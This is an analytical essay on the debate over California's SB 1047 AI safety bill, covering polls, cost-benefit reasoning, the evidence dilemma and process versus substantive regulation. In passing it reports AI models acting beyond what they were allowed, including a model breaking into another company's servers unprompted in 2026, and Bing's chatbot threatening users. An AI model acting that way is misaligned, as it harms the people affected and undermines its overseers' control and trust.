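Supporters often quoted the developers' own warnings. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us". In his letter to Newsom, Amodei predicted serious misuse in perhaps as little as one to three years.

On September 9, 2024, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these dangers. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI.

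Ng's complaint that companies gain from exaggerating the dangers of AI doesn't fit these employees well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so staff who signed were contradicting their employers. But 120 people are a small fraction of the companies' workforces, and the most worried employees were the most likely to sign. Their statement was also a forecast, and by 2026 it looked much more accurate about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

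The large developers had also promised governments that they would test their models and publish safety policies, and supporters wanted to make those promises binding. "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework," Bengio wrote. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, Wiener argued in hearings that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they will face.

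Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, said Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly.

Bengio's comparison also applies in part to the bill itself. In the same article, he praised the bill as light because it relied on developers' own assessments of risk, so companies would still have graded most of their own homework. But the bill would have added a yearly outside audit, let employees report cheating, and prevented companies from dropping the assessments when money ran short.

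Bengio also joined Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in writing to the state's leaders on August 7. They answered the charge that the risks were science fiction. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) reasonably argued that the risks were uncertain in their exact nature and timing but "probable and significant enough" to justify testing and basic precautions. They also argued that if the risks were fictional, companies should not object to being accountable for them. This is less convincing, because companies must pay for audits and lawyers whether or not the danger is real.

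### The pace of lawmaking

The four professors also predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look like a mistake "within a year", once the next generation of models appeared. They were partly right. By the summer of 2025, three leading developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help beginners make biological weapons. Opponents can point out that the companies did this without SB 1047.

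Supporters' second reason to hurry was that Congress seemed unlikely to act. Wiener, Bengio and the other professors all said they would have preferred federal rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill "premature" and said it would duplicate federal efforts. But the main federal effort was President Biden's executive order, and Wiener had warned that the Republican platform promised to repeal it. His concern proved justified when President Trump repealed the order less than four months after Newsom's veto.

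Fast progress is also a reason for caution about regulating, because rules can go out of date as quickly as they are passed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* observed that computing costs were falling quickly, so a competitor might train a model six months later and escape regulation. For example, a model that cost $110 million to train would have been covered, but an equally dangerous one that cost $90 million the next year would not.

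For Amodei, the key dilemma of AI regulation was that serious risks were near, which made rules urgent, but the methods for reducing those risks were still changing, as research does. He recommended very adaptable rules. A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 1047's successor and wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its state lobbyist, Beauclarine Thomas, was still making the argument in Massachusetts in 2026, describing the choice as "state action versus no action" (GBH, *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations*, 2026).

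### The lesson of social media

The bill's third sponsor was Encode Justice, a youth organization. Sunny Gandhi, the organization's vice president, wrote in the CalMatters guest commentary *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that social media companies had promised to connect the world, but had grown without rules and damaged mental health, elections and privacy. He did not want to repeat this with AI. Wiener and the women's political committee Fund Her also made this comparison.

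The comparison is persuasive about politics, because an industry is easier to regulate before it has billions of users and many lobbyists. Wiener noted that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had not meaningfully regulated technology in decades. Teri Olle, who directed Economic Security California Action, told Lovely that AI companies were "allergic to regulation because they've never been meaningfully regulated".

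The comparison with social media is a weaker argument for SB 1047 in particular. The harms of social media built up visibly over years, and legislators failed to respond to evidence they already had. This history supports acting quickly on harms people can see, such as biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage suicidal teenagers. Critics of SB 1047 could have used it to argue that present harms should come first.

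An early law on social networks might also have addressed the wrong problems. A legislator writing one in 2006 would probably have worried about strangers contacting children, and might easily have missed the recommendation algorithms that later drew much criticism. SB 1047 was less prone to this mistake because developers would have kept updating their own protocols, but its list of critical harms was still a guess about what would go wrong.

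The experience with social media doesn't show how to deal with a danger that gives no early warning. Evidence that a platform makes teenagers unhappy builds up over years, but an epidemic might be the first clear sign that a model can help someone start one.

### Is testing cheap?

The professors called SB 1047 "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks. It required no license, and developers who had been careful would not have to pay for a catastrophe. The professors complained that there were fewer rules for dangerous AI systems than for "sandwich shops or hairdressers". Anthropic had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company that could afford a covered model. If testing and audits cost $5 million, they would add at most 5 percent to the cost of computing for a covered model, and a single critical harm would cost far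 more. Whether the expense is worthwhile also depends on how likely the tests are to prevent such a loss, which is harder to estimate.

Opponents mostly worried about other burdens. A test burdens a developer little if the model passes, but a false alarm may lead the developer to hold back a harmless product for months while competitors sell theirs. Meta shared Lofgren's fear that developers would stop releasing open models. Startups rely on such models to keep their costs down, so the bill could have hurt companies it didn't cover.

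LAist reported that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and a founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway. The veto was not enough to protect the American lead, though the law might have widened the gap.

### Waiting for standards

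Lofgren had objected that the science of AI safety was too young for legislation, and Wiener had answered that a legislature that waited for perfect clarity would never act. An industry lobbyist made Lofgren's point to Lovely by contrasting AI with aviation, which has established best practices. Lovely replied that AI companies wanted to wait for settled science before regulation, but not before building stronger models.

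The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't tell a legislator what to write into a law. Amodei gave a better answer in his letter. He agreed that immature science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", but thought it was also a reason to make companies invest in the science. He thought SB 1047 would do this by requiring companies to have a safety protocol and counting a poor one against them if something went wrong.

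Amodei favored process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as testing, documentation and reporting. Such a law can require a developer to look for dangers and explain its precautions without specifying which tests to use. He thought more detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, which meant August 2026 at the earliest.

A company might write a weak protocol and follow it faithfully. SB 1047 tried to prevent this by requiring reasonable care. But without accepted practices, nobody can be sure what reasonable care is, and a developer might find out only from a jury. A legislature that acts early has to accept some of this uncertainty or settle for rules that require very little.

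The professors also used aviation to warn about relying on companies even after standards exist. They wrote that regulators had let Boeing largely regulate itself, with "horrific" results for the public and the industry.

### What did the public want?

Both sides claimed that voters agreed with them, and both had polls to prove it. The results depended heavily on the wording.

The bill's sponsors polled voters with almost the same question in two surveys. For David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), interviewers described a proposal that would make companies test the most powerful AI systems before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons", the company would have to add reasonable safeguards or answer to the attorney general. The American Prospect reported that the lobbying arm of the Center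 for AI Safety had commissioned this poll. The other survey was YouGov's national *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which Economic Security Project Action paid for, according to its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Neither question mentioned costs or critics.

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that erred in the other direction. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency, that it would make "small startup companies" pay up to tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. They read nothing about weapons or power grids. In an earlier question, they had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. The state had about 18 million jobs at the time.

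Wiener called the poll question the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". The chamber said the wording came from the bill. The part about an agency was accurate at the time of the poll, before the August amendments, but very few small startups spend $100 million on computing for one model.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulation, included arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI and Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI, wrote the questions together for a later poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

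| Poll (2024) | Who was behind it | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | A sponsor of the bill | The case for | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | A group that favors regulation | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | California Chamber of Commerce | The case against | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September (national) | A sponsor of the bill | The case for | 78% | 12% |
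| AIPI, September | AIPI with Dean Ball | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The last of these deserves the most weight, because a critic of the bill helped write it. It suggests that about six in ten California voters supported SB 1047 after a short and fairly balanced description. Respondents also heard the main objection in this debate, that AI laws should focus on current harms, along with arguments about concentrated power and about leaving long-term risks to Washington. Even so, 54 percent agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28 percent with its opponents. Because respondents heard the three arguments together, the result doesn't show what voters thought of each.

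Few voters had firm views. In AIPI's July poll, 38 percent weren't sure how their legislators should vote. The much-quoted 80 percent who wanted Newsom to sign came from a YouGov question with no "not sure" option. Just before it, 10 percent of the same respondents had said they were unsure about the bill. Polls also can't show whether AI is dangerous, only whether people want protection in case it is.

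AIPI also asked about Anthropic's proposal in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. Sixty-nine percent of respondents wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm, and 17 percent preferred to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. AIPI's summary of the choice left out the parts of Anthropic's plan that applied before harm, such as the duty to publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, so support for the actual plan may have been higher.

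Answers about who should act depended just as much on wording. When the chamber's pollster asked whether AI policy was best handled at the federal or state level, 51 percent chose federal and 25 percent chose state. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, while 34 percent still wanted to leave it to the federal government.

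## How much evidence should a law need?

Pollsters asked Californians whether the state should act before an AI disaster, but not how strong the evidence of danger should be first. AI researchers call the problem of when to act on limited evidence the *evidence dilemma*. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues explain that AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also said that after a sudden leap in AI's abilities it might be too late to reduce the danger.

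Some harms hardly raise the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, so a legislator who wants to ban deepfake pornography has little reason to wait. But SB 1047 dealt mainly with future models, and the evidence about them comes from laboratory studies, modeling and theory.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but says that for severe harms, waiting for conclusive evidence is "not a viable option". The company therefore sorts risks into those it works on now and those it defers until it knows more about the AI abilities involved. It expects its research to reveal the deferred dangers in time. A legislature could sort risks the same way, but it doesn't run the research, so it would need someone to tell it when the evidence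 had changed.

### An older version of the dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the same problem in 1980. Society can still control a technology while it is young, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) quote this passage and complain that people who cite it usually ignore the rest of his work.

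A technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how people and institutions adjust their behavior around a technology, until groups with an interest in its survival obstruct any effective rule. California's anti-discrimination bill, AB 2930, ran into this problem because the banks, insurers and hospitals that opposed it already relied on automated decisions. By contrast, few businesses yet depended on the models SB 1047 covered, but nobody could show what those models would do.

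Collingridge recommended decisions that people could correct if they turned out to be wrong, because he did not think better prediction would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred choices whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to fix, and that he wanted society to keep several technical options open. His cautionary examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Both took years to build, came in large and expensive units, and needed specialized infrastructure, so any mistake was hard to undo.

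Collingridge's advice applies to laws as well as machines. Legislators can drop a reporting duty more easily than a licensing system with its own agency, staff and licensed companies that benefit from keeping competitors out. Because nobody can recall an open model, the advice counts against hasty open releases as well as rigid laws.

### When does a rule pay for itself?

A simple test compares the harm that a rule prevents in an average year with what the rule costs. The rule is worth having if

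*r × p × L > C*

Here *L* is the loss from a disaster, *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster without the rule, *r* is the share of that risk the rule removes, and *C* is the rule's yearly cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule removes a fifth of the risk (*r* = 0.2) and costs $20 million a year (*C*), which is what four developers would pay if testing and audits cost each of them $5 million. The break-even value of *p* is *C* divided by *r × L*. If the chance is higher than that, the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

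| Loss from the disaster | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% |

SB 1047 set a minimum loss of $500 million for some kinds of critical harm. With these figures, a rule against disasters of that size would be worth its cost only if California could otherwise expect one about every five years. The case for the bill therefore depends mostly on disasters much larger than the minimum.

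The test also helps separate the critics' arguments. Lofgren was questioning *p* when she said there was little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and *r* when she said that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Tests that miss the danger remove little of the risk. If the rule removed only 2 percent of it, the break-even chance for a $10 billion disaster would rise from 1 to 10 percent. To answer this second objection, the bill's supporters would need evidence that the precautions work, rather than better evidence that AI is dangerous.

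### What is waiting worth?

The test treats *p* as known, but legislators in 2024 didn't know it and could hope to learn more. Whether they should have waited depends on what they would have learned and what they could still have done about it.

In another invented example with the same $10 billion disaster and the same rule, the yearly chance of disaster is either 5 percent or 0.1 percent. Legislators think there is a 1 in 5 chance that the higher figure is right.

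1. If the chance is 5 percent, the rule prevents $100 million of expected harm a year and costs $20 million, a gain of $80 million.
2. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the rule prevents only $2 million and still costs $20 million, a loss of $18 million.
3. Weighting the two cases by 0.2 and 0.8 gives an expected gain of $1.6 million a year.

The next table compares three policies over ten years, without discounting later gains and losses.

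| Policy | If the chance is 5% | If the chance is 0.1% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a permanent rule now | +$800 million | −$180 million | $16 million |
| Wait a year, learn the chance for free, then decide | +$720 million | $0 | $144 million |
| Adopt the rule now, learn the chance, then keep or repeal it after a year | +$800 million | −$18 million | $145.6 million |

Waiting is worth nine times as much as the permanent rule, even though the permanent rule passes the basic test. Legislators who wait lose a year of protection, but they avoid paying for a useless rule for ten years. The revisable rule is slightly better than waiting because it gives legislators the same freedom to change course and also protects people in the first year.

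Its advantage over waiting is only $1.6 million, though. Waiting would be better if there were even a 2 percent chance that legislators could not repeal the rule after learning that the danger was small. Repeal could be hard because a company that sells safety audits, for example, would have a reason to defend the rule whatever the evidence showed.

The assumption that legislators learn the answer simply by waiting is just as important, and it favors waiting. Developers hold much of the evidence about their own models and may not share it. If legislators learned nothing during the year and then passed the permanent rule anyway, waiting would be worth $14.4 million, slightly less than passing the rule at once. If they could learn the answer only from tests and reports that the rule required of developers, every year of delay would also postpone the evidence. Starting such a rule a year late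 would cost $16 million.

Real cases fall in between. Say legislators have a 30 percent chance of learning the answer in a year without the rule, and a 60 percent chance with it. If they have a 75 percent chance of being able to repeal an unnecessary rule, adopting it now is worth about $21 million more than waiting. If that chance is only 40 percent, waiting is worth about $6 million more. The better choice here depends on how much evidence the rule produces and how easily legislators can undo it.

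The industry's growing influence may make a law harder to pass later, which also favors acting early. If a later law had only an even chance of passing, waiting and learning for free would be worth $72 million instead of $144 million.

The other is the size of the disaster. For a loss of $100 billion, roughly the damages for an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, the rule is worth more than it costs if the chance of disaster is 5 percent and breaks even if the chance is 0.1 percent. Legislators would have no reason to reject it in either case, so finding out which figure is right would be worth nothing. A year's delay would cost an expected $196 million. A legislature therefore needs less certainty about the chance of a disaster when the possible loss is larger, provided that the rule does remove a fifth of the risk.

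### Can anyone estimate the chance?

Anyone can make such a calculation favor a rule by choosing a large enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, warn against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, not to people making them.

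Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
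- **Judgment.** A forecaster can give a number without a model behind it, and ask people to trust her record.

The third kind of estimate varies widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

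A good record doesn't help much either, since it is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet under a common scoring method it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

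Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to give reasons the people affected could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They give the example of restrictions on open models, where the people affected could fairly ask what the forecaster's estimate was based on.

This objection is strong against a law supported only by an estimate of the chance of extinction. It is weaker against SB 1047, whose critical harms included events with closer precedents. Criminals attack infrastructure every year, and investigators can study their methods and the damage they caused. That evidence would give some basis for estimating how much AI adds to the risk, though the estimate would still be rough. There is much less evidence for estimating the risk of an engineered epidemic.

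Legislators also don't always need a precise figure. In the $100 billion example, they only have to judge whether the yearly chance is above 0.1 percent. But if reasonable estimates run from 0.1 to 5 percent and the break-even point is 1 percent, as in the $10 billion example, legislators can't use the estimates to settle the question, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

They still favor policies that would help on balance even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they think forecasters can usefully predict nearer events, such as when AI will reach a given score on a test. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and the claim needs as much support as the forecasts they criticize.

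### The precautionary principle

If nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, a legislature might choose caution. The *precautionary principle* makes this caution a rule. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes its strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. TechEquity's demand that AI developers prove their tools harmless is close to this form, although the group was mainly concerned with work and housing.

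Sunstein, a law professor, rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every choice creates risk, including the choice to do nothing, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids every choice. Applied to a new model, it would forbid the developer from releasing the model, because someone might misuse it. It would also forbid the state from blocking the release, because the model might have helped doctors catch cancers earlier. Sunstein grants in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the principle can do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

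SB 1047 was milder than the strong form of the precautionary principle. It prohibited the release of a model only if the risk of critical harm was "unreasonable", which left room to weigh the risk against the benefits. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to prove that their models were safe. If the attorney general had sued, the state would have had to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, as plaintiffs ordinarily do.

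In a later article, *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein considers the harder case in which people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He mentions fears of an AI catastrophe as a possible example. One answer is *maximin*, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A Lawfare article uses maximin to argue for precautionary AI regulation. According to the article, passing a law that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can measure the costs and benefits.

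Strictly applied, maximin does not support a law like SB 1047. Because no test catches everything, a catastrophe could happen with or without the law, and the worst outcome with the law also includes its cost. Maximin can favor the law only if it is applied to the possible values of *p* rather than to outcomes. If the yearly chance might be anything from 0.1 to 5 percent, the worst case is 5 percent. A $10 billion disaster then means an expected loss of $500 million a year without the rule and $420 million with it, including the rule's cost. This version recommends the rule, but only by assuming that the most alarming estimate is correct, so a legislature that always reasoned this way would let the most pessimistic forecaster determine policy.

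**Precaution can also cause deaths.** If a medical model would save 100 lives a year, a false alarm that delays it by three months would lead to 25 deaths, a loss of $250 million at $10 million a life. If the rule caused one such delay every ten years on average, its yearly cost would rise from $20 million to $45 million. The chance of the $10 billion disaster at which the rule breaks even would then rise from 1 to 2.25 percent.

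Patients whom an unreleased model would have saved are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. But they are no more hypothetical than the victims of a future epidemic, and a critic who wants evidence of the danger should also produce evidence of the delays. The objection about delays is strongest against rules that stop releases, and weaker against a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which doesn't delay anyone's treatment.

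### How high a standard of proof?

Five days before Newsom's veto, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which cited the dispute over SB 1047 as a sign that experts did not agree on the evidence. The signers included Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, who had criticized the bill, and Narayanan. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Otherwise, they warned, major legislation might do more harm than good.

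They did not define either phrase. On its most natural reading, their principle matches the calculation above, in which a permanent rule needs much better evidence than one legislators can easily revise. It does not settle whether SB 1047 was highly committal. The researchers supported much of what such a bill might contain, including more transparency, a register of capable models, and a system for reporting misuse and its consequences. But they thought several questions about these measures, such as which developers to cover, needed more study first. They found no solid evidence behind existing thresholds based on computing power.

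Their most practical suggestion was a blueprint that would match possible findings to responses in advance. For example, legislators could agree that if a controlled trial shows a model doubles beginners' success at making a virus, an outside laboratory must test such models before release. People who disagree about whether that will happen could still agree on what to do if it does.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter test that December. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". In his view, the discussion of these risks still consisted largely of hypotheticals.

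Casado used "marginal risk" more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues, who counted any added risk. He meant a new class of risk, such as the one internet worms introduced, that calls for a fundamental change in policy. If AI made attacks on hospitals ten times as common without changing how they worked, the marginal risk would be large by Kapoor and colleagues' definition and arguably zero by Casado's.

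Casado cited earlier false alarms to support his skepticism. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He was right about GPT-2, and the example shows that fears about a new model can be mistaken. But it was evidence about the models of the time, and by July 2026 a model had broken into another company's servers without being told to.

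He also dismissed the fear that deepfakes would sway the 2024 presidential election, one of the harms that many critics of SB 1047 had said deserved more attention than catastrophe. So a high standard of proof can count against laws on present harms too. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research center, said there hadn't been "massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination" either.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that looking only at the risk each AI project adds can hide a large total. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points over the baseline set by earlier models. Together they have raised it by one percentage point, though each can truthfully say that it added almost nothing.

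SB 1047 partly avoided this. Its exception for publicly accessible information applied only if the information was available from sources other than a covered model, so a developer couldn't defend itself by pointing out that a competitor's covered model gave the same instructions.

A legislature might instead wait until experts agree. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes rigorous evidence, which comes from transparent, replicable and sound methods, from scientific consensus, the general agreement among experts that forms as such evidence accumulates. He considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best summary of the evidence, but finds no established process for reaching a consensus on AI policy. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, create one modeled on the UN's climate panel. Until such a process exists,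 a law that has to wait for consensus may wait indefinitely, because nobody has the job of announcing that experts agree.

### Is the evidence itself biased?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct reply to these calls for evidence. It quotes Lofgren's letter and Newsom's veto message as examples of the view it opposes. It agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard makes evidence harder to get, because the available evidence is incomplete in predictable ways.

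Some of the evidence stays inside companies. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily check whether a language model insults a group of people, and developers can train it not to. Subtler prejudice in how the model describes people often remains and is harder to detect. A policy based on the existing evidence will therefore neglect some present harms as well as future ones.

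Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successful flights are good evidence that a shuttle doesn't usually explode, but they are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 20 from 1 in 2,000.

Finally, the companies that would have to obey the rules produce or pay for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, and Casper and colleagues cite a study finding that most academic computer scientists had at some time worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Five of the 17 signers of the 2024 statement, including Li and Stoica, had company ties that the statement did not disclose. In October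 2024 the researchers added a note that several of them had other affiliations, without saying which. The omission is a fair reason to read the statement more carefully, though it doesn't show that the statement's argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. To show the resemblance, they print three quotations with the subjects removed and ask readers to guess the source. The quotations come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later regretted his part in its campaign and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

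Comparing quotations proves less than it seems to, because an honest scientist may use the same words as a paid lobbyist when the evidence really is thin, and sometimes the feared harm never arrives. By 1965, strong evidence already showed that smoking caused cancer, and cigarette companies worked to cast doubt on it. In August 2024, nobody inside or outside the AI companies is known to have had comparable evidence that a frontier model would cause mass deaths.

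The precedent fits present harms better, because software had discriminated against people for years while companies argued that new rules were unnecessary. For catastrophic harm, its main lesson is that it matters who holds the evidence. If a state lets developers decide what to measure and publish, it cannot tell whether evidence is missing because the danger is small or because nobody has looked.

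### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers may do with their systems. The rules Amodei favored are process regulation. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and are usually less burdensome if they turn out to be unnecessary.

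SB 1047 contained both kinds. The table sorts its main duties and shows what each would have revealed.

| Duty in the final bill | Kind | What the state or the public would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety protocol, and publish it with redactions | Process | How the developer planned to test and protect the model |
| Assess the model before release and keep detailed results | Process | Whether it could cause a critical harm |
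| Hire an outside auditor every year and publish the report with redactions | Process | Whether the developer followed the law |
| Send the attorney general a yearly statement signed by a senior executive | Process | How much risk the developer thought remained |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Process | Thefts, escapes and failures of control |
| Let employees report dangers without retaliation | Process | Problems that managers had kept quiet |
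| Record who rents enough computing power to train a covered model (cloud companies) | Process | Who might be training one |
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | Process | Little |
| Be able to shut the model down | Substantive | Little |
| Build in reasonable safeguards against critical harm | Substantive | Little |
| Do not release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Substantive | Little |

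A few entries are debatable. The duty to protect a model counts as process because it governs how a developer works, but good security against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than filing a form. The shutdown duty is listed as substantive because it would have barred companies from building a model they couldn't turn off. Casper and colleagues would only have developers document their security measures and any shutdown procedures, not meet a particular standard.

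Most of the bill was thus process regulation, and critics who called for better evidence were opposing several ways to get it. The incident reports might have been especially useful. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might well have qualified. But the 72-hour reporting deadline ran only from when the developer learned of an incident, so the duty would not have exposed the break-ins that Anthropic overlooked for about three months.

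Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that a government could pass without first settling how dangerous AI is. In February 2025 they compared the EU and six countries against the list. The EU fully met nine of the 15. The United States met one, by having an AI safety institute. None of the seven let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. SB 1047 would have told courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those for comparably powerful models.

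Requiring developers to record test results also counters an incentive not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later read such an email to a jury. A duty to record results makes it harder to follow that advice. It also narrows the gap in knowledge that Shavell counted against regulation. But it doesn't remove the incentive, and a developer that fears a lawsuit may choose tests that its model is likely to pass. That is one reason to have outside auditors, who could at least report that the tests were poor.

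The distinction also clarifies the dispute over thresholds. Critics such as Newsom objected that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger. Casper and colleagues reply that, for a process rule, a poor threshold makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call "practically negligible". That understates the burden of yearly audits, and opponents of AB 2930 complained about the expense of its impact assessments, which were also process rules. But requiring unnecessary paperwork is much less serious than banning a harmless model. SB 1047 used the same thresholds for both kinds of duty, so the objection was stronger against its limits on release than against its reporting rules.

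Opponents can also call process rules a slippery slope, because the reports might lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. This answer is good but incomplete, because legislators also respond to lobbying and frightening headlines. A single alarming incident report might lead to a bad law.

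The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models needed the most evidence, but legislators did not need all of it in 2024. The ban would have applied only to a model whose own risk was unreasonable, and the required tests would have helped to show which models those were. A developer whose tests found nothing worrying could have released its model. But the bill didn't define "unreasonable", so companies might have withheld harmless models or released dangerous ones, depending on how cautious they were.

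Only some parts of the bill were also easy to revise. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027, and developers would have had to review their protocols annually. But the $100 million threshold could change only with inflation unless the legislature amended the law, and the developers' duties had no expiry date. Legislators unsure about the danger could have set the ban on release to expire after three years unless renewed, while keeping the reporting rules in force to help them decide whether to renew it.

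## How did later laws treat the two kinds of harm?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on AI policy from three experts: Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had warned that the bill would hurt American open models.

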